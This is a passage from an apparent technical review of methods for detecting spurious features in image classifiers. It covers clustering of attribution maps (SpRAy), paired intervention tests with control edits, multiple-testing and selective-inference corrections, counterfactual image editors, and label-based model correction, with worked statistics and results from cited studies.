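| Images | Resizing | One main cluster, two with 10 and 1 images, and one empty |
| Attribution maps | Isomap | Four of similar size, with black frames in all of them |
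| Images | Isomap | Four, mostly sorted by colour |
| Maps and images together (GEBI) | Isomap | Four, including one of framed images and one with most of the rulers |

The GEBI clusters were the easiest to interpret. One contained mostly dark lesions with clear borders, and another contained textured lesions with many visible structures. A third contained photographs with round or rectangular black frames, which some magnifying instruments leave. The last contained mostly light lesions, often with a ruler in view.

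Including the images in the clustering makes it easier to see what a cluster has in common, but it makes the clusters weaker evidence about the model. Framed photographs look alike, so they may form a cluster even if the network ignores the frames. When the researchers clustered only the maps, the framed photographs were spread across all four clusters. The evidence that the network relies on frames therefore comes almost entirely from the test that followed.

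Mikołajczyk and colleagues suspected that the network relied on the frames and rulers. Removing these from photographs is difficult, so they inserted them instead. They added the same black frame to every image, and rulers at slightly different sizes, angles and positions. For comparison, they also added red circles at random places, because no photograph in the collections they considered contains one. The table shows how many percentage points each insertion changed the network's output by for 884 randomly selected lesions.

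| Inserted feature | Malignant lesions, average | Malignant lesions, largest | Benign lesions, average | Benign lesions, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | 30.77 | 62.43 | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | 2.21 | 22.01 | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | 2.27 | 15.51 | 1.50 | 12.78 |

The black frame raised the number of benign lesions that the network called malignant from 31 to 228. The researchers divide the increase of 197 by 884 and report that 22.29% of the predictions changed. It is unclear whether all 884 lesions were benign, because the paper describes them as malignant and benign but then uses 884 as the number of benign ones. If some were malignant, the share of benign lesions whose predictions changed was higher than 22.29%.

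Red circles changed the output by about as much as rulers did, even though the network could not have learned anything about red circles from its training data. The average effect of a ruler is therefore no larger than that of an arbitrary mark. Rulers may matter in some cases, since the output for a few images changed by around 20 points, but red circles also had some large effects.

The red circle is a less suitable comparison for the frame because it covers much less of the image. The network might respond to any large dark area, or to any change along the edges. A frame of the same shape in grey or skin colour would help separate these explanations. The insertion test also does not show how many real photographs with frames the network would classify differently without them. Testing this would require removing the frames, for example by cropping them out and cropping unframed photographs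 by the same amount for comparison.

### Comparing each edit with a control edit

A control edit should disturb the image as much as the main edit does, but leave the suspected feature alone. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) builds this comparison into its definition of reliance, for models that answer questions about pictures:

$$\text{reliance} = P(\text{wrong answer after misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong answer after control edit})$$

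To test whether a model infers an object from its surroundings, the researchers erase the object from the picture, leave the things that usually accompany it, and ask the model whether the object is there. As a control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, so any damage from the erasing is the same in both cases. To test reliance on text, they paste in a sentence that denies the object is present, and use one that confirms it is as the control. This control is less neutral, because the confirming sentence may help the model answer correctly and so make the difference larger. The researchers also tried placebo edits on two models, which changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

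For an ordinary classifier, the control can be an equal-sized patch elsewhere in the same image, filled in the same way. Suppose an investigator has 40 photographs that a classifier labels as horses. Erasing the caption changes the answer in 30 of them, and erasing the control patch changes it in 4. In 3 photographs, both edits change the answer. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Control edit changes the answer | Control edit does not | Total |
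|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing the caption changes the answer | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Erasing the caption does not | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The exact McNemar test is a standard way to judge such paired results. It excludes the 3 photographs where both edits changed the answer and the 9 where neither did, because they are not evidence that one edit matters more than the other. Of the remaining 28 photographs, the caption edit alone changed the answer in 27 and the control edit alone changed it in 1.

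If the caption were no more important than the control patch, each of these 28 photographs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. There are 2²⁸ = 268,435,456 possible sequences of 28 tosses. One of them has no result on the control side, and 28 have exactly one, so 29 sequences are at least as lopsided as the observed result. The probability is 29/2²⁸, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. A result this lopsided towards the control patch would also have counted against equality, so the test doubles the number:

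$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 28}{2^{28}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The investigator should also report the size of the effect, which the p-value does not measure. The caption edit changed 75% of the answers and the control edit changed 10%, a difference of 65 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49 to 81.

The calculation assumes that the photographs are independent. If the 28 photographs came from five photo shoots, and those within each shoot were nearly identical, there would be only five independent results. Even if all five pointed towards the caption, *p* would be 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. This is a realistic worry when searching for spurious features, which often come from a single photographer or website.

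### Edits that do too much

An edit can change the output simply by making the image look unnatural. Covering the caption with a grey rectangle removes the text but adds a shape the classifier may never have seen there. Control edits reveal part of this effect. The investigator can also repeat the test with several fills, such as grass, a blurred version of the corner and a digital reconstruction of the background. If all of them lower the horse score by similar amounts, the fill is unlikely to be the cause.

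A natural-looking edit can still alter a second feature. For example, erasing a hurdle may also erase the horse's raised forelegs or the shadow under its body. To account for this, researchers can measure what else changed and compare the edit with one that alters only the second feature.

Sometimes two features cannot vary separately. *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing* (2026) studies this with 4,000 small synthetic images, each containing an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. The area of such an ellipse determines its perimeter, so doubling the area multiplies the perimeter by √2. Its brightness is independent of both. The researchers check whether an edit brings the target feature to the requested value, whether area and perimeter change together as geometry requires, and whether brightness stays the same.

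The same checks are useful for testing a classifier, but how the editor should behave depends on the claim. If an investigator wants to know whether a model responds to a cell's area or its perimeter, an editor that preserves the usual relationship between them cannot help, because it always changes both. The investigator would have to keep the area fixed and lengthen the outline, for example by stretching the cell. If the result looks unlike any real cell, it may be better to make a claim about size in general.

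### Letting a generative model make the edit

Generative models can alter features that are hard to erase by hand, such as lighting, background or hair colour. Many of them produce counterfactuals, which are edited images that the classifier labels differently from the original. If a positive score *f(x)* means that the classifier accepts the original label, the usual search is

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\ d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{x} \text{ looks like a real image}$$

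where *d* measures how much the edited image $\tilde{x}$ differs from the original. This reverses the order of the tests described so far. Instead of naming a feature and changing it, the investigator lets the program find a change that alters the answer and then has to say what changed. It can suggest a rival explanation that nobody had considered.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that small, realistic changes to an image are not enough to show what a classifier relies on. If a photograph of a face is already near the boundary between "smiling" and "serious", faint, unrelated pixel changes may switch the classification. Such an edit exploits a local irregularity in the classifier and reveals little about how it treats faces in general. They think it is more useful to change the mouth clearly and leave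 everything else alone, even if the total change is larger. They also consider it more important for the edited image to reveal the right feature than to look good.

Their program, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), trains a second model to imitate the classifier with a smoother response. It uses this model to guide the search, but still uses the original classifier to check whether the answer has changed. It also restores the original pixels in regions that do not need to change. After finding one edit, it blocks that change and looks for another. For instance, if a classifier responds to a hat, a bow tie and the background, and the first edit removed the bow tie, the next edit has to leave the bow tie in place and might remove only the hat.

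Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, found that SCE still has problems with faces, often changing a classifier's answer by painting masks and textures that did not look like real faces. These edits also fooled other classifiers, so an edit that works on several models may still be meaningless to a person.

Their own program, DiDAE, comes closer to testing one named feature at a time. A large pretrained vision model turns the image into a list of numbers, and a dictionary supplies directions in which to change the list, each ideally standing for one concept. DiDAE moves the list along one direction until its value in that direction matches the highest or lowest found in a set of real images. A generative model then turns the changed list into an image. On a simple synthetic dataset, DiDAE made about 48 edited images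 per second and SCE made 0.02, so testing thousands of images is more practical with DiDAE.

An edit counts as a verified change of answer only if it passes two checks. The classifier must give a different answer for the finished picture, and the chosen component must have moved in the intended direction when the program turns that picture back into numbers. The researchers applied these checks to a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, whose training images they had selected so that it would rely on jets of water. Before the program drew any pictures, a simple approximation of the classifier predicted 444 changed answers for the water jet and 309 for a component with the automatic label "hertfordshire". The real classifier changed its answer for 109 of the water jet pictures, and 92 passed both checks. For "hertfordshire", only 4 pictures passed both checks. Without them, an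 investigator might have spent a long time on "hertfordshire".

The checks do not show that the edits left everything else unchanged. In another experiment, DiDAE suggested that a classifier used railway tracks to tell freight cars from passenger cars. Edits to the "tracks" component often redrew the whole scene, and many left no railway car in it. The classifier's answers might have changed because of the missing car as much as because of the tracks. The name was also misleading, because the component represented a view down a receding track, not rails anywhere in the picture.

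Retraining gives some further evidence. For the fireboat classifier, the researchers added edited pictures to the training data with their original labels, so that the water jet no longer predicted the label. Average accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on real test images without a water jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on those with one. This pattern is expected if the classifier had relied on the jet, and unlikely if the edits had merely exploited meaningless pixel patterns.

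Other recent methods have aims that can conflict with a test of reliance. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) lets a user switch named concepts on and off. The program is meant to preserve both the rest of the image and the correlations between features, so switching off a hurdle could also change the pose if hurdles and jumping usually go together. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) restricts how much spurious features change, on the grounds that altering them often does not give a meaningful explanation. This may suit someone who wants to know what would make a face look older, but it would hide a classifier's reliance on a caption. Software agents can also plan the edits and measure the change in score, as in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance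 with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025).

### Testing many clusters

An investigator who tests enough clusters will find an effect by chance. With a threshold of *p* < 0.05 and 20 independent tests of features that do not matter, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Testing three clusters in each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes would produce 150 false positives on average if none of the features mattered.

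The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each *p* would have to be below 0.0025. If only one of the two edits changed the answer in each of ten photographs, and it was the caption edit in nine of them, *p* would be 0.02. That is low enough for a single test at 0.05, but too high when there are 20 tests. The result of 27 against 1 would pass even with 200,000 tests.

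Bonferroni's correction is strict and can discard real effects that belong on a list of candidates for closer study. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings on the list. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position *i* with 0.05 × *i*/*m*, where *m* is the number of tests. It keeps all results up to the last one that falls below its limit. For the p-values 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.4, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure keeps the first four results, while Bonferroni's correction would keep only the first.

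With either method, the investigator needs to count every test. Trying each of three fills with two ways of measuring the score on 20 clusters makes 120 tests, even if the report mentions only the best one for each cluster.

### Clustering and testing on the same images

Another problem is that clustering produces groups that differ even when the data contain no real groups. Suppose someone draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and splits them into an upper and a lower half. The averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6. This difference would be overwhelmingly significant in a standard two-group test, even though the split created it.

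In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points with no real groups, found three clusters in each, and tested whether two of the clusters had different averages. The ordinary test produced far too many small p-values.

Splitting the data did not solve the problem. The test still produced far too many false positives when it was run only on points left out of the clustering, because each of these points had been assigned to a cluster by its nearest neighbours, so its position determined its cluster. The same would happen if an investigator assigned new attribution maps to the caption cluster because they were bright in the corner, then tested whether maps in that cluster were brighter in the corner than others.

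Gao and colleagues propose a test that takes the clustering into account:

$$p = P\left(\text{difference at least as large as observed} \mid \text{the clustering returns these two clusters}\right)$$

The calculation involves hypothetically moving the two clusters closer together or further apart and checking when the algorithm would still find them. In one example, the cluster averages were 4 apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more, so the test compares 4 only with distances in that range. The full method also holds some other properties of the data fixed, which makes the calculation possible but may make real differences harder to detect.

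Chen and Witten (2022) developed a similar test for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) compares clusters on one measurement at a time, which for attribution maps could be the relevance in one grid cell. *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers several comparisons at once. It is unclear how well these methods suit attribution maps. The basic model of Gao and colleagues assumes independent measurements that follow a bell curve with the same spread, but neighbouring cells in a map often have similar relevance, and many cells may be close to zero.

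Intervention tests avoid much of this problem because the clustering did not use the classifier's outputs for the edited images. The choice of images can still exaggerate the effect. Suppose that erasing the caption lowers the horse score by 0.8 in 40 captioned photographs and by 0.1 in another 60, an average drop of 0.38. If the caption cluster contains mainly the first 40, where the maps are brightest on the caption, a test on the cluster will show a drop close to 0.8, which is correct for the cluster but more than twice the average for all the captioned photographs.

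It is therefore better to set some images aside before clustering. The investigator forms the claim using the other images, and then someone who has not seen the maps or the classifier's predictions marks which held-out images contain a caption. Choosing test images by what they visibly contain, instead of by their maps, avoids the circularity that Gao and colleagues found. Pictures from the same photo shoot should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out images may be near copies of the ones used to form the claim.

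### When the output does not change

If erasing the caption does not change the classifier's output, the classifier may not rely on the caption, but there are other possible explanations. The horse alone may be enough for the answer, so that the caption matters only when the horse is hard to see. Erasing both the caption and the horse, or inserting the caption into other images, can show whether this is the case. The edit may also have left part of the caption visible, or the probability may have been too close to 100% to change noticeably. The caption may also matter only in a kind of image that the test did not include.

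Small tests can miss large effects. If an edit changes no answers in 10 independent images, the true share of answers it changes could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence limit). With no changes in 40 images, the limit is about 7%. To support a claim that a feature hardly matters, the investigator should decide before the test what effect would be too small to care about, then use enough images to rule out anything larger. A *p* above 0.05 is not enough, because a test on a handful of images would nearly always produce one.

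It also helps to show that the test could have found an effect. The investigator can apply the same kind of edit to something the classifier almost certainly uses, such as the horse's head, or test a second classifier deliberately trained to rely on captions. If the answers change in either check but not in the original test, a faulty edit becomes a much less likely explanation for the original result.

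## How often clustering recovers a known feature

To measure how often clustering finds the feature a classifier relies on, researchers need to know that feature beforehand. They usually plant it in the training images, check that the model has learned to use it, and compare the clusters with a list of which images contain it.

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in this way because they needed the clusters to produce group labels, which give each image's class and whether it has the spurious feature. Many methods for correcting a faulty model require these labels. Labelling thousands of images by hand is slow, but if all the images with the feature form one cluster, a person can label them together.

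### Five datasets in nine versions

| Dataset | What the classifier should tell apart | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark and bright red squares | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling and unsmiling faces | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Blond and other hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with and without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
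| Follicles | Early and growing ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle |

Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except Follicles, each with 1,000 images. In the symmetric version of Smiling, 490 unsmiling faces have a faint watermark and 10 have a bold one, and the numbers are reversed for smiling faces. In the asymmetric version, 250 unsmiling faces have each type of watermark, but only 10 of the 500 smiling faces have a bold one. The other datasets follow the same pattern. The researchers used 800 images from each version for training and 200 for validation, so each rare group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. They left Follicles unchanged, with 1,507 images and 93 training images in its smallest group.

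They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on each version. On symmetric Squares, it correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, but only 51.1% of a test set with equal numbers from all four groups, and only 1.8% of its worst group. The network had therefore learned to rely on the background. The networks trained on the Blond images relied less on gender than this one did on the background, and their accuracy in the worst group was about 40% in both versions.

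### Searching for the clusters

The researchers computed relevance with CRP at different layers of the network and tried four clustering algorithms. The algorithms almost never produced usable labels, although DBSCAN occasionally did. Large differences in group size may explain the failures.

Plotting the spectral embedding with t-SNE or UMAP, a similar method, and outlining groups by hand in ViRelAy worked better. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but often broke the largest one into pieces. An investigator who does not know how many strategies to expect could easily mistake these pieces for separate strategies.

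The choice of layer mattered most. A middle layer gave the clearest clusters for Squares, while one of the last layers usually worked best for the other datasets. How easy the heatmaps were to read did not predict how well they clustered. Some CelebA maps were easy to interpret but did not form useful clusters, while unclear maps of the Squares images often clustered very well. Success seems to depend on whether the maps are consistent within a group and different between groups.

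This search produced usable labels for five of the nine versions. It failed for asymmetric Smiling and both versions of Blond, and it worked in only one of the two classes for symmetric Camelyon17. One sentence in the paper lists symmetric Smiling as the version left out, but the tables give results for symmetric Smiling and none for asymmetric Smiling.

The table below shows how well the clusters identified the rare groups. The last column follows from the percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

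| Version | Rare group | True size | Images the clusters put in it | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Unsmiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
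| Camelyon17, symmetric | Metastases, hospital A | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Metastases, hospital B | 10 | 11 | 9 |

For unsmiling faces with a bold watermark, the reported label accuracy is only 20%, because 24 of the 30 images in the cluster did not belong there. But the cluster contained 6 of the 10 images that did belong. Since only 2% of unsmiling faces have a bold watermark, the cluster would be useful to someone looking for a suspicious pattern, but much less useful as a set of labels for retraining.

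Overall accuracy would be misleading here. The labels from the clusters were right for 964 of the 1,000 Smiling images, but labelling every smiling face "bold" and every unsmiling face "faint" would be right for 980 without finding any image from the rare groups.

The labels were also poor in some larger groups. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue was split evenly between two hospitals, and only about 67% of its labels were right, compared with 50% for guessing. For Follicles, about 88% were right, compared with 82% for assigning every image to the larger group in its class. The paper's group sizes for Follicles do not match its description of the dataset, so it is unclear which percentage belongs to which group.

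### Clusters of something else

Some of the failed searches produced clear clusters based on other features. A few Camelyon17 images from hospital A have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, all of these happened to be in the healthy class, and the clusters separated images with and without the bar. The Blond images often clustered by background colour instead of gender.

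Delzer and Bender count these cases as failures because the clusters did not give them the labels they needed. But SpRAy may still have worked as a way of finding faults. If the network used the black bar as a sign of healthy tissue, the cluster had exposed a second spurious feature that nobody had planted. The researchers did not test this because they had no labels for the bar or the background colours, but they could have erased the bar and measured the output.

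The success rate could therefore understate how often clusters reveal any spurious feature. It could also overstate how often an investigator would find the planted one, because Delzer and Bender knew what they were looking for while they adjusted the settings.

A failure is also weaker evidence against clustering if the network hardly used the planted feature. This may partly explain the results for Blond, where the network relied less on gender. It cannot explain the result for asymmetric Smiling, where the network's accuracy in its worst group was 1.0%, which shows that it relied heavily on the watermark. The researchers still found no usable clusters in that case.

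### Correcting models with labels from clusters

Delzer and Bender then tested whether the labels were good enough to correct the networks. They compared four methods that need group labels:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
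- **P-ClArC** finds a direction in the network's inner activations that separates images with the feature from images without it, and removes that direction.
- **RR-ClArC** uses the same kind of direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

The table gives average group accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in the four groups) on test images. In each pair, the first number is for true labels and the second is for labels from clusters.

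| Version | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
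| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

Averaged over all 20 combinations, true labels raised accuracy by 10.6 points and cluster labels raised it by 7.8. Cluster labels lowered accuracy in only one case, RR-ClArC on Follicles, from 72.5% to 68.8%. Correcting the network with imperfect labels was therefore often better than not correcting it. But these averages leave out the four versions that had no usable labels.

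A fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), does not need group labels. It uses the SCE program to edit images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD scored 94.5% on symmetric Squares, 79.6% on symmetric Smiling and 83.9% on Follicles, higher than any of the other methods. However, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

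### Why two validation images are not enough

On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did better with labels from clusters (86.8%) than with true labels (79.6%). The difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the final model. Better labels cannot explain it, since the two sets agreed on 997 of 1,000 images.

For each of the four methods that need group labels, they kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, they also searched through many settings. With two images in a rare group, accuracy there can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points, more than most of the differences in the table.

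Trying many settings makes this worse. Suppose a model classifies 30% of rare images correctly. In a symmetric dataset, which has two rare groups, it has a 0.3⁴ = 0.8% chance of getting all four rare validation images right. Among 100 such models, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 56% if their results are independent. A single model that classifies 80% of rare images correctly has only a 41% chance of getting all four right. The search can therefore easily select a poor model that was lucky over a much better one.

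RR-ClArC has many settings, including the layer and the penalty strength, and small adjustments changed its results sharply. Group DRO has far fewer settings, which may be why its results were steadier. With true labels on symmetric Squares, three RR-ClArC models tied for the best validation score, and the reported 79.6% is the average of their test results.

Wrong labels add to the problem because they also affect the validation images used to choose a model. On symmetric Smiling, RR-ClArC scored 68.7% with true labels and 57.0% with labels from clusters. Training with cluster labels did produce a model that would have done about as well on the test images as the best model trained with true labels. That model was among the 20 with the highest validation scores, but the cluster labels were not accurate enough for it to be selected.

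Follicles has more images in its rare groups, but its validation scores based on cluster labels were almost unrelated to the test results. Even with true labels, the chosen setting was not always good. P-ClArC appears to do slightly better with cluster labels (78.3%) than with true labels (76.6%), but a different setting with true labels would have reached 81.1%. The test set is small, with about 150 images and probably about a dozen in the smallest group, so one image can change the result by around two points.

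Delzer and Bender trained one starting network for each version, so differences of a few points are weak evidence about label quality. The large drops for RR-ClArC do suggest that cluster labels can be risky with sensitive methods.

### Clustering activations instead of maps

Other researchers have clustered a network's activations (the outputs of its units) instead of attribution maps. Activations show how the network represents an image, but not which parts of that representation affect the answer.

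In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) planted coloured patches in small photographs of cats and dogs. In training, each cat had a 90% chance of a red patch and each dog a 90% chance of a blue one. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it relied on the patches. Kroeger and Bindschaedler ran k-means separately on the activations of four layers and described each image by its path, the sequence of clusters it passed through.

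Three paths covered almost all of 10,000 images:

| Images in the path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue in all but 2 |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red in all but 5 |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | Many colours |

At least 50 of the 52 cats in the first path must have had blue patches. The network therefore represented them like dogs with blue patches and unlike other cats, which is strong evidence that the paths follow patch colour.

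Kroeger and Bindschaedler also measured purity, the share of images in a path that belong to its most common class. Purity was 0.96 when colour matched the animal and 0.54 when it did not. A network that really recognised cats and dogs would also have pure paths, so the high value alone would not reveal a problem. The fall to 0.54 shows that the paths followed something other than the animals.

This was an easier task than the one Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy. The patches had distinct colours, and cats and dogs were clustered together, so the few cats with blue patches could be grouped with thousands of dogs. SpRAy usually clusters one class at a time and would have to separate those 52 cats from about 4,900 other cats. But when both classes are clustered together, the clusters in the last layers may largely reflect which answer the network gives. Someone also still has to look at the images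 to notice the patches.

*Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis* (Stano, Benesova and Marták, 2020) applies a related method to brain scans. The method models each unit's usual activations with two bell curves and records which of the two, if either, a new image's activation falls into, turning the image into a string of zeros and ones. The program then finds the known images whose strings differ from the new image's in the fewest places and shows them to a doctor for comparison.

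To evaluate the program without doctors, the researchers divided classes into known subgroups, such as Alzheimer's patients with a particular kind of shrinkage in the brain. If $s_i$ is 1 when the *i*-th most similar image comes from the same subgroup as the new one, and 0 otherwise, the score for *k* images is

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{s_i}{2^i}$$

If the first and third of three images match, the score is 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625, out of a maximum of 0.875. A low score may not mean the program failed, because the network may treat two subgroups the same way. For spurious features, researchers can avoid this ambiguity by first checking that the planted feature changes the model's answers.

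Stano and colleagues mention SpRAy as another method that groups images by how a model processes them. But clustering activations and clustering attribution maps can produce different groups. If a network represents a watermark clearly in its activations but doesn't use it to choose a class, the watermarked images could form a cluster in the activations but not in the attribution maps.

### Can people spot an unknown feature in the maps?

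Even when maps contain evidence of a spurious feature, people may overlook it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with single explanations, not clusters, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs.

They used an insertion test to confirm that a model relied on a feature. They added the feature to images that the model had not assigned to the planted class and measured how often its answer changed to that class. They called the model spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every feature and class.

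They then compared maps from four gradient-based methods using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When a hand X-ray contained the tag, the spurious model's maps were fairly similar to an ideal map marking only the tag, with average scores of 0.65 to 0.81. The methods did much worse when the spurious signal was blur. Maps from normal models also often highlighted the tag, with scores of 0.41 to 0.81 across the three datasets. A cluster of maps that highlight the tag could therefore appear even if the model does not rely on the tag.

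For hand X-rays without the tag, three of the methods produced considerably different maps for spurious and normal models, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. This difference would not help much in practice, because an investigator usually has only one model, and two normal models might also differ by that much.

In a user study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious features. The table gives the median ratings.

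| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Sensitivity to named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heatmaps made participants somewhat more doubtful about the spurious model, but not doubtful enough to reject it. Only participants who had received a warning and were shown the model's sensitivity to named concepts clearly rejected it, and that method requires someone to choose the concepts beforehand. SpRAy might help people notice a pattern by showing them many similar maps together, but the study did not test this.

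Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied later in 2022 in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a simple test, maps of pure noise still scored above 0.96 on all three of the earlier study's measures. They propose training a classifier to judge from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. Accuracy of 50% would mean that the classifier had found no useful information.

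For each planted feature, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on images of simple shapes. They trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart using 70 models of each, then tested it on the other 60. Given heatmaps, the classifier was 72% to 83% accurate on flat shapes and 99% to 100% accurate on three-dimensional ones. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost as accurate for images from unaffected classes that did not contain the feature, where people could see no sign of a problem.

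The maps evidently contain more information than people notice. But the classifier needed 140 models, each known to have been trained with or without the same planted feature. An investigator with one model and an unknown fault has no such set. The classifier also does not identify the spurious feature.

### Which features clustering recovers

Simple features that produce consistent maps are the easiest to recover. Delzer and Bender reliably got accurate labels only for background brightness in Squares. Gender was the hardest feature, probably because a network has to combine many cues, such as hairstyle, make-up and a beard. Two men may have different maps even if the network uses gender for both. The watermark was surprisingly difficult, given that SpRAy had found the caption in the horse photographs. But the caption was either present or absent, whereas every CelebA face had a watermark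 and only its opacity varied.

Features confined to one place, such as the caption, are often easier to find in pixel maps than diffuse ones. People and algorithms had trouble with background blur and with the colour cast in healthy tissue. However, the background in Squares, which fills most of the image, was easy to recover using relevance from a middle layer. A diffuse feature can therefore be recovered if some layer represents it clearly and the investigator finds that layer.

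Rare features are also harder to recover, but it is less clear how much rarity matters by itself. The clusters contained 9 or 10 of the 10 rare images in each Squares group and 8 or 9 in the Camelyon17 groups where the search succeeded. In symmetric Smiling, with groups of the same size, they contained only 6 and 7. A few images may be enough only if their maps are very similar. To separate the effect of rarity from that of map similarity, researchers could plant the same watermark in 1%, 5% and 20% of a class and rerun the search with the same settings.

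## Naming a cluster without domain knowledge

When researchers plant a spurious feature, they know what to look for in the clusters. With an ordinary dataset, the investigator has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common, judge whether that feature is a legitimate basis for the label, and think of other features that could explain the same maps. Sometimes the investigator has to do this without knowing much about what the images show.

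Anyone can do all three tasks for the caption on the horse photographs, because ordinary experience of photographs is enough even to suggest rival explanations, such as other text or a patch of high contrast. A lay reader may be unable to do any of the three with medical images.

### What a lay reader misses in a follicle

The Follicles dataset of Delzer and Bender contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, the small sacs in which egg cells mature. The classifier has to distinguish primordial follicles, the earliest stage, from growing ones. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the granulosa cells. A single ring of them means the follicle is primordial, while several rings or extra cells inside the ring mean it is growing. Growing follicles also tend to be larger, but size is not a valid criterion.

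Suppose one cluster contains mainly large follicles whose maps are bright around the rim. A lay reader might describe the images as "round shapes with dark dots", which fits most of the dataset. Size is easy to overlook because it varies continuously and many follicles are close to the border between small and large.

Someone who did notice the size would probably approve of it, since it seems natural for a growing follicle to be large. The classifier's accuracy would not make them suspicious either, because a classifier that used only size would be right for 82% of the images. Of the 931 primordial follicles, 776 are small, and of the 576 growing ones, 459 are large.

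The bright rim fits a classifier that responds to size, but it also fits one that correctly responds to the layers of cells. A person who has never heard of granulosa cells is unlikely to think of the layers, and would also have trouble designing a test to distinguish the two explanations. Enlarging a picture of a primordial follicle adds no layers, but it also enlarges every cell, and only someone familiar with the tissue can say whether the result still looks like a possible follicle.

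The spurious feature is easier to see in the Camelyon17 images, which show either healthy tissue or tissue with breast cancer metastases. Images from one hospital are pinkish, and those from the other are more purple. But a lay reader cannot tell whether the pink color comes from the equipment or the disease.

| Task | Caption on a horse photograph | Colour of a tissue slide | Size of a follicle |
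|---|---|---|---|
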